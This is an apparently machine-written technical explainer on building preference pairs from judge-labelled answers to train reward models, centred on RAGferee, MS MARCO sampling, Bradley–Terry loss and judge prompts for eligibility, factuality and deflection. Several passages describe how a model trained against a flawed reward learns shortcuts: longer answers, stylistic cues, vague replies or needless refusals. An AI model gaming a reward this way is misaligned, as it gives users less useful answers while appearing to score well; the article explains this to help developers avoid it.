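# Building chosen and rejected pairs from judge-labelled answers to train reward models, with stratified sampling across models and query types

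## What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model reads a query and an answer and returns a single number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into the score. The score has two main uses. A system can generate several answers to a query and keep the one that scores highest. The score can also be used to train another language model. That model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the model being trained so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This second use is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward model a proxy objective, since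 it stands in for preferences that nobody can write down as a formula. Errors in the reward model carry over to the model trained against it. If the reward model gives high scores to long answers, for example, the other model will learn to write long answers, whether or not they are better.

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same query, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. A reward model could instead be fitted to grades that people give each answer, but grades are hard to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a rater who may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. The marks in a pair are only relative. As Lambert points out, both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and a reward model can still learn from the pair if the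 marking is sound.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training on such marks takes a formula that connects scores to choices. The standard one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so one writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. For a chosen answer with score $r_c$ and a rejected answer with score $r_r$ this becomes

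$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1, the preference probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the preference probability, which is 0.27 for the original scores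 and 0.73 for the swapped ones. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. For example, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. More generally, Zhao proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a query leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs between queries.

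It also follows that whatever the two answers have in common drops out, and whatever sets them apart is available for lowering the loss. A small calculation shows how little the loss depends on the feature being a good one. Take some feature, say a closing summary, that appears in exactly one answer of every pair, and suppose that this is the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs. Let the reward model add a weight $w$ to the score of any answer with the feature and ignore everything else. Its average loss is

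$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(w) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-w),$$

which is smallest at $w = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. There it equals 0.50, well below the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing. Nowhere in the calculation does it matter whether closing summaries make answers better. If the feature sat on the chosen side in exactly half of the pairs, the best weight would be zero. That second case is the reason for balancing pairs at all: a feature that predicts the chosen answer without making it good is a shortcut, and balancing is an attempt to take away its predictive value.

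The choice of rejected answers has a large effect on what a reward model can learn. Zhao notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar produce noisy labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports using a stronger language model to write the bad answers and a weaker one to write the good answers for part of a set of 82,000 pairs, because the two answers would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

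### Comparing two answers, or labelling each one alone

In early RLHF, people decided which answer was better. Their time is expensive, so many developers now use a judge, a language model prompted to assess answers against written criteria. A trained reward model still has advantages over such a judge. Lambert reports that judges of this kind tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward modelling, and a judge that writes out its verdict is also slower than a model that returns a score directly.

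A judge can compare two answers side by side and say which is better, or it can label each answer separately, for example on whether the answer meets the query's requirements and whether the source text supports it. With separate labels, a fixed rule then makes the pairs, taking an answer that passes as chosen and one that fails as rejected. Human-annotated data also comes in both forms. *Nemotron-Cascade* draws on HelpSteer2, where annotations cover five aspects, including correctness and verbosity, and on HelpSteer3, where each pair has a preference from –3 to 3. A rule can also make pairs from ratings. Lambert cites the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs the highest-rated answer to a query with a randomly drawn lower-rated one.

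If every answer has a label, developers can train a reward model to predict the labels directly, without pairs. They train what Lambert calls outcome reward models this way, using solutions marked correct or incorrect. But answers to easy queries pass more often than answers to hard ones, so a model trained on single labels can lower its loss by learning to recognise easy queries. Pairing prevents this because both answers in a pair respond to the same query.

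Labelling answers singly takes fewer judge calls than comparing them in pairs, and the labels can be reused. If seven generator models (the language models that write the candidate answers) each answer a query, seven calls to the judge are enough to settle all 21 possible pairs. Direct comparison takes 21 calls, or 42 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) puts the number of judge calls needed to rank $N$ answers at the order of $N$ for single judgments and $N^2$ for comparisons. Sorting methods that use fewer comparisons are unsafe because the verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who later adopts a stricter definition of the chosen answer can also pair the same labelled answers again without calling the judge.

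Separate labels also record why an answer was rejected. A verdict that answer A is better than answer B doesn't show whether B missed the question or invented a fact. With a label for each problem, a developer can count how many rejected answers failed in each way and change the proportions.

The last advantage of judging each answer alone is that it avoids order bias. A judge that compares two answers may favour the first or the second because of its position, so developers often have to run both orders and combine the verdicts. Judging answers alone also seems to be less sensitive to style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. After each judge had picked the answer it preferred, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering,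 and the judge assessed the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. Newer judges may well have different rates, but in direct comparison the judges with 70 billion parameters or more flipped about as often as those with 3 billion.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues produced answers that all obeyed the same formatting instructions and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were allowed to. A judge that has to compare two answers will usually pick a winner, and if the substance is equal, it will choose by style. Such pairs are about the worst training data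 for a reward model, since style is the only difference the model can learn from.

Order can also affect scores when a judge rates one answer at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe that a judge choosing from a list of score options is effectively answering a multiple-choice question. They rearranged the options of a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. For most of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two, which is a problem for anyone who uses yes-or-no labels. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the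 order of the criteria also shifted the scores.

When several answers competed, changing only the order of the options changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders was enough for most judges. Three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten would give, and strongly biased judges gained the most from averaging.

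Single labels also have drawbacks, mainly that they are coarse. If seven of ten answers to a query pass every criterion and three fail, 21 of the 45 possible pairs have a chosen and a rejected side, and the other 24 are ties. If all ten pass, the query yields no pairs. Among the answers that pass, one may be complete and clear while another barely does the job, but neither the labels nor the pairs record this difference. Side-by-side comparison has an advantage here because the judge can measure each answer against the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites earlier work in which comparisons agreed better with human judgments, and other work in which adversarial answers, which are designed to fool the judge, succeeded more often when it scored answers singly. That last finding seems to conflict with the 35% and 9% reported by Tripathi and colleagues,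 but the two concern different threats, and ordinary generator models answering ordinary queries are closer to the stylistic case.

For building training pairs, labelling each answer separately is probably better than comparing two answers directly, provided the criteria can be put as fairly plain questions about one answer. A tie wastes some computation, but one can generate more answers. A false preference does more harm because it enters the loss with the same weight as a true one. Comparison may still work better for qualities such as tone, which are a matter of degree.

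### Answers that rest on retrieved text

Whether a given text supports an answer is a plain question of this kind, and it is central to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the query and adds them to the prompt as context, from which a language model writes an answer. According to *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), this gives the language model relevant and up-to-date knowledge for questions that depend on it. An answer can read well and be true but still have no support in the passages, because the model drew on its training data instead. If the search found nothing useful, the right answer is a deflection, a reply that the context does not contain an answer. A reward model for RAG therefore takes the context as input along with the query and the answer, but still uses the same Bradley–Terry loss.

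Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, built 5,000 preference pairs for this purpose out of an existing question-answering dataset, with a judge that labelled each answer alone and rules that turned the labels into pairs. Their work is the running case for the steps of the method:

1. Select queries so that every type is present.
2. Generate answers to each query with several generator models.
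3. Label each answer with a judge.
4. Pair a chosen with a rejected answer by rule.
5. Balance the pairs across generator models and query types.
6. Train the reward model on the pairs.
7. Test it on pairs that it has not seen.

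## Selecting queries so that every type is represented

Coman and colleagues took their queries from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset made from the logs of the Bing search engine. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes 1,010,916 anonymised questions, answers that people wrote for them, and about 8.8 million passages from web pages that Bing retrieved. The training set of version 2.1 has about 800,000 queries, each with ten short passages labelled by whether they contribute to the answer.

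Some types of query are much more common than others in search logs. In the part of MS MARCO that Coman and colleagues used, about two thirds of the queries ask for a simple fact and almost a fifth concern health, while fewer than 2% need information from the past few days. Using every query would have kept all the rare ones, but it would have taken much more computing time. For the 50,000 queries they selected, writing the answers took 192 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) and labelling them took 256. These two steps would have taken about 4,480 GPU hours for ten times as many queries. Describing the queries took only 48, so it made sense to do that first and then decide which ones to answer. A random tenth would have contained only about 900 queries that need fresh information, spread over dozens of topics.

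### Rewriting, filtering and classifying

People type search queries in fragments, so DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, first rewrote each one as a proper question. One example in its prompt turns "depona ab" into "What is Depona AB?". The prompt forbids changing the meaning, but a fragment can be ambiguous, and whoever typed that one may have wanted the company's address. The generator models and the reward model then work with the rewritten query. Because the reward model wasn't trained on raw queries, a developer who later wants to apply it to them would do well to run the same rewriting step first.

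DeepSeek-V3 also checked whether each query was valid, using five tests. A query has to be understandable, unlike "What about the US's?", and answerable, unlike "How tall is the tower?", which doesn't specify the tower. It has to be harmless and seek information, which excludes requests for poems. It also can't rest on a false premise, such as that Confucius replaces his brake pads. A query counts as answerable if it is specific enough for anyone to answer, even if it can't be answered from its context.

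Coman and colleagues sampled only from valid queries, but they don't say how many failed the validity filter. They dropped the 38% of queries for which MS MARCO records no answer, which leaves 496,000 of the 800,000, and they put the remaining collection at about 500,000. Either very few queries failed or the filter came after this count. The filter also limits what a reward model can learn from the pairs, which should contain almost no queries where the best answer corrects a mistaken assumption or declines for safety reasons. Developers who need those cases have to add them from elsewhere.

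The same language model then classified the queries by four characteristics:

- Recency has three classes: evergreen for facts that don't change, slow-changing for facts that hold for a month or more, and fast-changing for queries that need information from roughly the past week.
- Popularity also has three, called head, torso and tail, which run from mainstream subjects to niche ones.
- Complexity has seven: simple facts, simple facts with a condition such as a date, sets (lists of things), comparisons, aggregations (counts and totals), multi-hop queries that chain several facts together, and queries that need heavy processing of the retrieved information.
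- Domain has 30, from health to online communities.

Queries can also be classified by the length of their reference answer, which doesn't require a language model. Coman and colleagues set the boundaries at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length, so short answers have fewer than 3 words, medium ones 3 to 19, and long ones more than 19. Queries without a reference answer form a separate class.

Some of these classes are rather subjective. DeepSeek-V3 judged a query's popularity from its wording alone, without search counts. The recency prompt gives "What is the latest iPhone?" as an example of a fast-changing query, although new iPhones usually appear once a year. This subjectivity matters less for sampling than it would for measurement, because even a rough classification spreads the sample more widely than none.

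### Signatures and the smallest strata

To sample on all these characteristics at once, Coman and colleagues joined each query's classes into a single key, which they call a signature. A question about the average time people spend brushing their teeth might get the signature evergreen–torso–simple–health–medium. All queries with the same signature form a stratum. There are 3 × 3 × 7 × 30 × 4 = 7,560 possible signatures, so a sample of 50,000 queries averages fewer than seven per possible signature. Many combinations must be rare or missing, such as fast-changing comparisons about religion that call for a long answer.

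Stratifying by combinations of characteristics prevents gaps that can arise when balancing each characteristic separately. For example, a sample could contain plenty of fast-changing queries and plenty of multi-hop queries, yet every fast-changing query could be a simple question about a share price. The drawback is smaller strata, since each added characteristic with four classes cuts the average stratum to a quarter of its size.

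The sampler goes through the strata from smallest to largest and draws queries at random within each. Suppose it must select 150 queries from a collection of 1,000, divided into strata of 900, 80 and 20. Proportional sampling would take 15% of each stratum, or 135, 12 and 3 queries. Equal shares would be 50 each, but the smallest stratum has only 20 queries. The sampler therefore takes all 20 and splits the remaining 130 places equally between the other two strata, at 65 each. If it started with the largest stratum and took up to 50 queries from each, it would end with 50, 50 and 20, which is 30 short of the target.

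In general, let $N_h$ be the number of queries in stratum $h$ and $n$ the budget. An equal quota filled from the smallest stratum up gives each stratum

$$n_h = \min(N_h, c),$$

where the cap $c$ is the value at which the $n_h$ add up to $n$. In the toy case, $c$ is 65.

This is only one reading of the method. Coman and colleagues explain that small strata receive their allocation before large ones, but they give no formula for the quota, so anyone reproducing the dataset from the paper has to choose a rule. Quotas proportional to the square root of stratum size, for example, would also fit the description. In the toy case they would give 104, 31 and 15, a milder correction.

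One can also classify queries during sampling instead of beforehand. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) includes a survey plan in which the sampler draws one unit at a time, classifies it, and discards it if its stratum is already full. This saves work when all strata are easy to fill, but saves little when some are rare. In the toy case, finding all 20 members of the smallest stratum would require classifying nearly the whole collection.

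### From 500,000 queries to 50,000

The selection changed the collection a great deal. The table shows the shares that Coman and colleagues report for several classes before and after selection. The last column gives the approximate fraction of each class that the sampler took, calculated from those shares and the rounded totals.

| Class | Share of 500,000 | Share of 50,000 | Fraction taken |
|---|---|---|---|
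| Simple | 66.49% | 32.26% | 5% |
| Multi-hop | 1.24% | 5.72% | 46% |
| Evergreen | 78.01% | 52.31% | 7% |
| Fast-changing | 1.78% | 8.20% | 46% |
| Head (mainstream subjects) | 9.84% | 17.62% | 18% |
| Health | 18.27% | 5.96% | 3% |
| News | 0.22% | 1.54% | 70% |
| Short reference answer | 15.96% | 26.62% | 17% |

Health remained the largest domain, but only slightly ahead of arts and entertainment. The share of online communities, the smallest domain, rose from 0.09% to 0.66%, which means the sampler took about 330 of only 450 such queries. The sampler could not make the classes fully equal, because a rare class eventually runs out of queries.

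Sampling heavily from the rare classes also brings in more of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 wrongly labels 1% of evergreen queries as fast-changing. Evergreen queries make up about 78% of the collection, so these mistakes would make up about 0.8% of it. Only 1.8% of the collection is labelled fast-changing, so roughly 44% of the queries in that class would not belong there. The true error rate is unknown, but a developer can roughly estimate it by reading a hundred queries from each of the rarest classes before paying for any answers.

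### Queries whose context lacks the answer

The class of queries without reference answers is meant to teach the reward model when a deflection is right. In MS MARCO, 38% of queries already have no recorded answer, but Coman and colleagues considered these too easy, so they made harder ones from queries that did have an answer. They tried to match each passage's web address to a full document in the TREC RAG 2024 corpus, which has about 10 million documents. If a passage that contributed to the answer had no matching document, they marked the query as unanswerable. Related passages often remained, so the generator models would see text on the right subject that lacked the necessary fact. This made about 143,000 of the 500,000 queries unanswerable.

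Coman (2025), in *Text-Graph Encoders and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives a sample pair for a query asking how Oprah Winfrey built schools. The context contains three related passages, about the graduates of her academy, its first graduation ceremony and a networking event, but none explains how she built anything. The rejected answer gives a founding year that appears in none of the passages, yet cites all three. The chosen answer copies the passages word for word. This is hardly a deflection, so the query may well have counted as answerable, but the rejected answer shows how easily related text can lead a language model to invent missing details.

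The method assumes that removing the passages that contributed to an answer also removes the answer, which will sometimes be false. Several web pages often state the same fact, and an annotator who had found it in one passage had little reason to mark another. The paper is also ambiguous about whether one missing passage was enough or all the contributing passages had to be missing. If one was enough, a query could lose one good passage and keep another that contains the complete answer.

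Such a query produces a reversed pair. For unanswerable queries, the chosen answer is a deflection and the rejected answer is an attempt, so an answer that correctly reports the remaining passage is rejected. The deflection label can't catch this because it only records whether an answer makes an attempt. However, these queries had a reference answer in MS MARCO before the relabelling, so a judge can look for that answer in the remaining passages, and the developer can discard the query if the judge finds it. Checking 5,000 queries takes 5,000 judge calls.

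Context length could also mislead the reward model. If passages without a matching document dropped out of the context, unanswerable queries would tend to have fewer passages than answerable ones. Both answers in a pair share the same context, so its length alone cannot distinguish them, but the model could still learn to prefer deflections whenever the context is short, because that would usually be correct in training. Comparing the number of passages in the two groups would show whether unanswerable queries do have fewer. If so, one can shorten some of the answerable contexts by removing passages that do not contribute to the answer.

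The number of unanswerable queries in the sample is uncertain. The paper's text gives 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%, but its figure shows 14.29%, which would be about 7,100. That percentage may come from adding 7,500 unanswerable queries to 45,000 answerable ones, though this is a guess. In either case, Coman and colleagues probably set the number of unanswerable queries separately. This class was almost twice as large as the short-answer class among the 500,000 queries but is about half as large or less in the sample, and equal quotas would not reverse the order. The final 5,000 pairs contain 10% unanswerable queries, so the discrepancy does not carry over into the training data.

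### Covering a population or estimating it

For stratified sampling, Coman and colleagues cite Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), which had a different purpose. It dealt with surveys that estimate the characteristics of a whole population from a sample. Neyman explains that the people who commission such surveys want results within months or even weeks and have neither the time nor the money to examine everyone. Some surveyors of the period used purposive selection, picking groups whose averages together matched known averages of the population. Kordos, in a history of Neyman's work on surveys, calls the paper a powerful rejection of that practice. According to the review *Sample survey theory and methods*, Neyman showed that random sampling within strata was preferable and introduced optimal allocation.

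Neyman's allocation gives stratum $h$ a sample of

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k},$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation, within the stratum, of whatever the survey measures. For a fixed total sample, and if every unit costs the same to examine, this makes the estimate of the population's average as precise as possible. A stratum gets more of the sample if it is large or if its members differ a lot from one another.

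In the toy collection, suppose a reward model prefers the right answer for 90% of the queries in the stratum of 900, 70% in the stratum of 80 and 50% in the stratum of 20. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome with success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives 0.30, 0.46 and 0.50. With a budget of 150, Neyman's formula allocates 128, 17 and 5 queries, which is close to proportional sampling and far from 65, 65 and 20. Five queries are far too few to train a reward model on the rarest type, although even 20 would be of little use for estimating overall accuracy, since that type makes up only 2% of the collection.

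Training can tolerate the distorted proportions because a reward model learns which of two answers to a given query is better, and this does not depend on how often people ask the query. The proportions still matter somewhat because every pair counts equally in the average loss. If a type becomes 4.6 times as common, as fast-changing queries did, it has 4.6 times as much weight wherever the model has to trade one type off against another. It is unclear whether RAGferee struck a good balance, since Coman and colleagues did not compare their sampling with a random sample of the same size, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best approach.

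An average over queries, by contrast, depends directly on the proportions. In the toy case, the accuracy on the rebalanced sample is

$$\frac{65 \times 0.9 + 65 \times 0.7 + 20 \times 0.5}{150} = 76\%.$$

If live traffic has the original proportions, the same reward model will be right on 0.90 × 90% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 50% = 87.6% of queries. The rebalanced sample makes its accuracy look much lower than that. If a reward model did best on rare queries, the rebalanced sample would overstate its accuracy instead.

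The repair is to measure the accuracy $a_h$ within each stratum and weight it by the stratum's share of live traffic, $W_h$:

$$A = \sum_h W_h a_h.$$

In the toy case, this means counting each sampled query from the largest stratum 13.8 times, each from the middle stratum 1.23 times and each from the smallest once. This works because the sampler drew at random within the strata, so the sampled queries fairly represent the ones left out. The estimate is less precise than one from a proportional sample, because 65 queries now carry most of the weight instead of 135. Its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a proportional sample of 150, so the rebalanced sample gives about the same precision as a proportional sample of 90.

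With real data, a test set of 500 pairs leaves most of the 7,560 possible strata empty, so a developer can't reweight by full signature and has to use broader groups. For recency alone, weights of 1.49 for evergreen queries, 0.51 for slow-changing ones and 0.22 for fast-changing ones return the 50,000 queries to the proportions of the 500,000. To match several characteristics, survey statisticians use raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on each of them. The final pairs need their own weights because they went through a second round of sampling.

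The share of each query type should come from the system where the reward model will be used. For example, Bing searches from a decade ago are a poor guide to what people now ask a company's support assistant. A developer can instead classify a few thousand live queries with the same prompts and use the resulting proportions as weights. Even then, the weighted result covers only queries that can yield a pair. Queries that every generator model answered well, or that every one failed, never reached the test set, so weighting cannot account for them.

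## Labelling each answer for eligibility, factuality and deflection

Coman and colleagues had 15 generator models answer the 50,000 selected queries. They used only models with permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, so that licensing terms wouldn't restrict the finished dataset:

- Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, from the same developer
- OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters
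- Mistral-Nemo, Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x22B
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters
- Phi-4, Reka Flash 3 and InternLM3-8B

The 15 models are less varied than they look, because six descend from Qwen. These six include DeepSeek's two models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models further on the output of a larger DeepSeek model.

If every generator model answered every query, as the paper's notation implies, they produced 750,000 answers. The final 5,000 pairs can use at most 10,000 of them, or just over 1%. With so many to spare, a developer can discard any answer whose label is in doubt.

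All 15 models received the same prompt, which told them to answer concisely, use only the supplied references and cite them by number. If the references were not enough, the models were to reply with a fixed sentence: "The provided references do not contain enough information to answer this query." Sharing one prompt means that differences between two answers come from the models, not their instructions. The bad answers contain mistakes the models made without being told to, unlike the deliberately bad answers in *Nemotron-Cascade*, so they should resemble the answers a reward model will score in use.

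### Three prompts for the judge

DeepSeek-V3, which had already rewritten and classified the queries, also judged the answers. It labelled them using three prompts, each containing different material.

| Label | What the judge sees besides the answer | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Query | Missing, attempted |
| Eligibility | Query and reference answer | No issues, minor issues, major issues, degenerate output |
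| Factuality | Query and context | For each sentence: supported, unsupported, contradictory, or needing no support |

All three prompts tell the judge to ignore any reasoning before the final answer. Some generator models, such as QwQ-32B and the two from DeepSeek, reason at length before they answer. A developer should also remove this reasoning before training, since the reward model would otherwise score text that the judge ignored.

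The deflection prompt is the simplest. It labels an answer "missing" if it expresses uncertainty, admits to not knowing or refuses to reply, and "attempted" if it makes any effort to answer, however poor. Many real answers do both, such as one saying that the references don't give the cost of a bridge but that similar bridges cost about two million dollars. The prompt has no rule for labelling these mixed answers. For an unanswerable query, the label decides whether the answer can be the chosen or the rejected one in a pair. A third label for mixed answers would let a developer leave them out.

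For eligibility, the judge compares the answer with the reference answer from MS MARCO. The prompt tells it to list the explicit and implied instructions in the query, rank them by importance, check both answers against each one, and reconsider its assessment before giving a verdict. "Minor issues" covers small omissions or errors, and "major issues" means that the answer misses a critical instruction or misreads the task. "Degenerate output" is for unusable text, such as an endlessly repeated phrase. The reference answer makes this partly a test of correctness, since a judge that sees "1969" in the reference will probably penalize "1971". The reference can also mislead the judge, because many reference answers are only a word or two long and some omit things that a fuller answer would rightly include.

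The factuality prompt asks for a label on every sentence, with a short rationale and, for supported and contradictory sentences, an excerpt from the context as evidence. The prompt contains a worked example in which the context states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. The answer to a question about their colours has four sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
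| Apples are red. | Supported | The context states it |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | The context gives yellow |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | The context has no prices |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support | It makes no factual claim |

The prompt tells the judge to be strict and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless it finds straightforward, indisputable evidence in the context. It allows outside knowledge only when that knowledge is trivial. For example, bananas are cheaper than apples in many shops, and unripe ones are green, but neither fact supports an answer if the context doesn't state it.

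That strictness probably affects some query types more than others. Suppose one excerpt gives a team's home wins and another its away wins, and an answer correctly adds them. The prompt lets the judge combine excerpts, but a strict judge could still mark the total as unsupported because no single excerpt states it. Aggregation and multi-hop queries depend on such steps, and they are among the rare types that the query selection was designed to include. If the judge wrongly fails good answers to these queries, the resulting pairs will train the reward model to score answers that rely on inference too low.

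Another weakness of the output format is that the judge writes its factuality label before its rationale, whereas for deflection and eligibility it writes its reasons first. A language model writes from left to right, so the factuality rationale can't influence the label. Swapping the two fields would require no extra output and might make the labels more accurate.

### Where to draw the line

Making pairs requires turning each of these verdicts into a yes or a no. A chosen answer to an answerable query has to be eligible and factual, and a rejected one has to fail at least one of the two. But an answer with minor issues could count as eligible or ineligible, and one with nine supported sentences and one unsupported could count as factual or not. Coman and colleagues don't say which verdicts pass when they describe how they built the pairs, and Coman repeats the description in his thesis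 without adding a cut-off.

The most likely answer comes from the benchmark that the prompts resemble. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test of how well language models keep to a document when they write long answers. One of its judge prompts has almost the same wording as RAGferee's factuality prompt, including the example about apples and bananas. Its eligibility prompt also compares an answer with a baseline answer and grades it as having no issues, minor issues or major issues. In FACTS Grounding, a single ungrounded claim makes an answer inaccurate, and only major issues make it ineligible. Coman and colleagues may have kept both rules, though this is a guess. Anyone with the released pairs could test it by running the prompts on the chosen answers and counting how many have minor issues or an unsupported sentence.

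The choice of rule can reverse a factuality verdict. The table shows the verdicts on the fruit example under three possible rules, first with and then without the sentence about green bananas.

| Rule for passing | Full answer | Without "Bananas are green." |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence that needs support has it | Fails | Fails |
| The context contradicts no sentence | Fails | Passes |
| At least half of the sentences that need support have it | Fails (1 of 3) | Passes (1 of 2) |

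The first rule suits a reward model for RAG best, because one invented fact can spoil an answer, but judge errors make it fail long answers more often. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of supported sentences as unsupported, independently of one another. A sound answer of one sentence then passes 95% of the time, one of three sentences 86%, and one of ten only 60%. Good long answers would be rejected more often than good short ones, and the reward model could learn to score shorter answers higher. The half-supported rule has the opposite fault, since a long answer can pass with an invented fact among nine true sentences. With either rule, the developer should compare the lengths of passing and failing answers before making any pairs.

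A score based on counting sentences also depends on how a model punctuates. If the excerpt supports only one half of "Apples are red and bananas are green", the whole sentence fails, because the excerpt must support a sentence fully. Written as two sentences, the same claims would score one out of two. Punctuation doesn't matter under the first rule, which is another argument for it.

Answers with minor eligibility issues can be handled in three ways. Counting them as eligible gives more candidates for the chosen side, but some of them will have omissions. If they are counted as ineligible instead, more of the rejected answers will have subtle faults, which the judge is more likely to be wrong about. They can also be left out of the pairs, so that chosen answers have no issues and rejected ones have major issues. With up to 15 answers per query, leaving them out seems the best default. One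 can do the same for factuality by requiring full support on the chosen side and at least one contradiction, or several unsupported sentences, on the rejected side. The drawback is that the reward model trains on fewer close calls.

### Why support is not enough

If factuality were the only label, the easiest way to pass would be to claim very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report and is told that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports this reply, but the reply is nearly useless. In another example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and learns only that the company faced challenges.

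An answer that only deflects can pass the factuality test, because the fixed sentence about insufficient references makes no claim about the subject and the judge can mark it as needing no support. When the context does contain the answer, only the eligibility label shows the failure. The judge can detect this failure because it has the reference answer, which shows that the question could be answered.

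A reward model trained on factuality alone would therefore tend to give high scores to vague answers and refusals, and a language model trained against it would learn to produce them. Eligibility alone would not be enough either, because the eligibility judge isn't given the context and would accept a complete and correct answer that the generator model had recalled from its training data.

How the two labels are combined also matters. RAGferee requires a chosen answer to pass both. Zhang and colleagues collected 35,000 training samples by having GPT-4o compare answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, then picking the chosen answer by majority vote across the four criteria. An answer with an invented fact can win this vote if it does better on the other three, and the invented fact may even make it look more comprehensive. Requiring an answer to pass both labels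 prevents this, but it treats a small factual error the same as a complete fabrication.

FACTS Grounding counts ineligible answers as inaccurate, so a model can't raise its score by evading questions. This lowered the average scores of the nine tested models by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, partly because those models had no incentive to evade. Reinforcement learning creates one, so eligibility probably matters more for reward models than these results suggest.

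### How often judges are wrong

Coman and colleagues did not compare the judge's labels with human ones, which they list as a limitation. Jacovi and colleagues used about 400 answers that people had labelled as accurate or inaccurate to test seven prompts on each of three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The judges' error rates depended heavily on the prompt. When it asked for one verdict on the whole answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the inaccurate answers, GPT-4o 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73%. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt that RAGferee's resembles, these rates fell to 56%, 32% and 34%. But Claude then failed 35% of the accurate answers, up from 7%, and it did better with another sentence-by-sentence prompt. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. With its best prompt, Gemini judged 87% of the answers correctly, but a judge that passed everything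 would have done about as well, because people had marked the great majority as accurate. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on accurate and inaccurate answers.

They also tried a second pass, in which the judge checked each sentence again against the excerpt it had cited. With this addition, GPT-4o passed only 18% of the inaccurate answers, but it failed 39% of the accurate ones. When used to build pairs, the second pass therefore lets fewer bad answers into the chosen side but puts many good ones in the rejected side. A developer could run it only on candidates for the chosen side and use the ordinary prompt for the others.

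Eligibility was harder to judge. With their best prompts, the three judges matched the human labels on 67% to 70% of 450 answers. The reported error rates imply that one label was twice as common as the other, so always choosing the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. All three judges had a higher macro-F1 when they saw the user's request without the document, which supports RAGferee's choice to leave the context out of the eligibility prompt.

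These figures don't transfer directly to RAGferee. FACTS Grounding has long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, whereas MS MARCO has short passages and its questions often need only a short reply. Newer judges should do better than these, which date from 2024, but DeepSeek-V3 appeared in the same year, and nothing in the published work shows that it was much more reliable.

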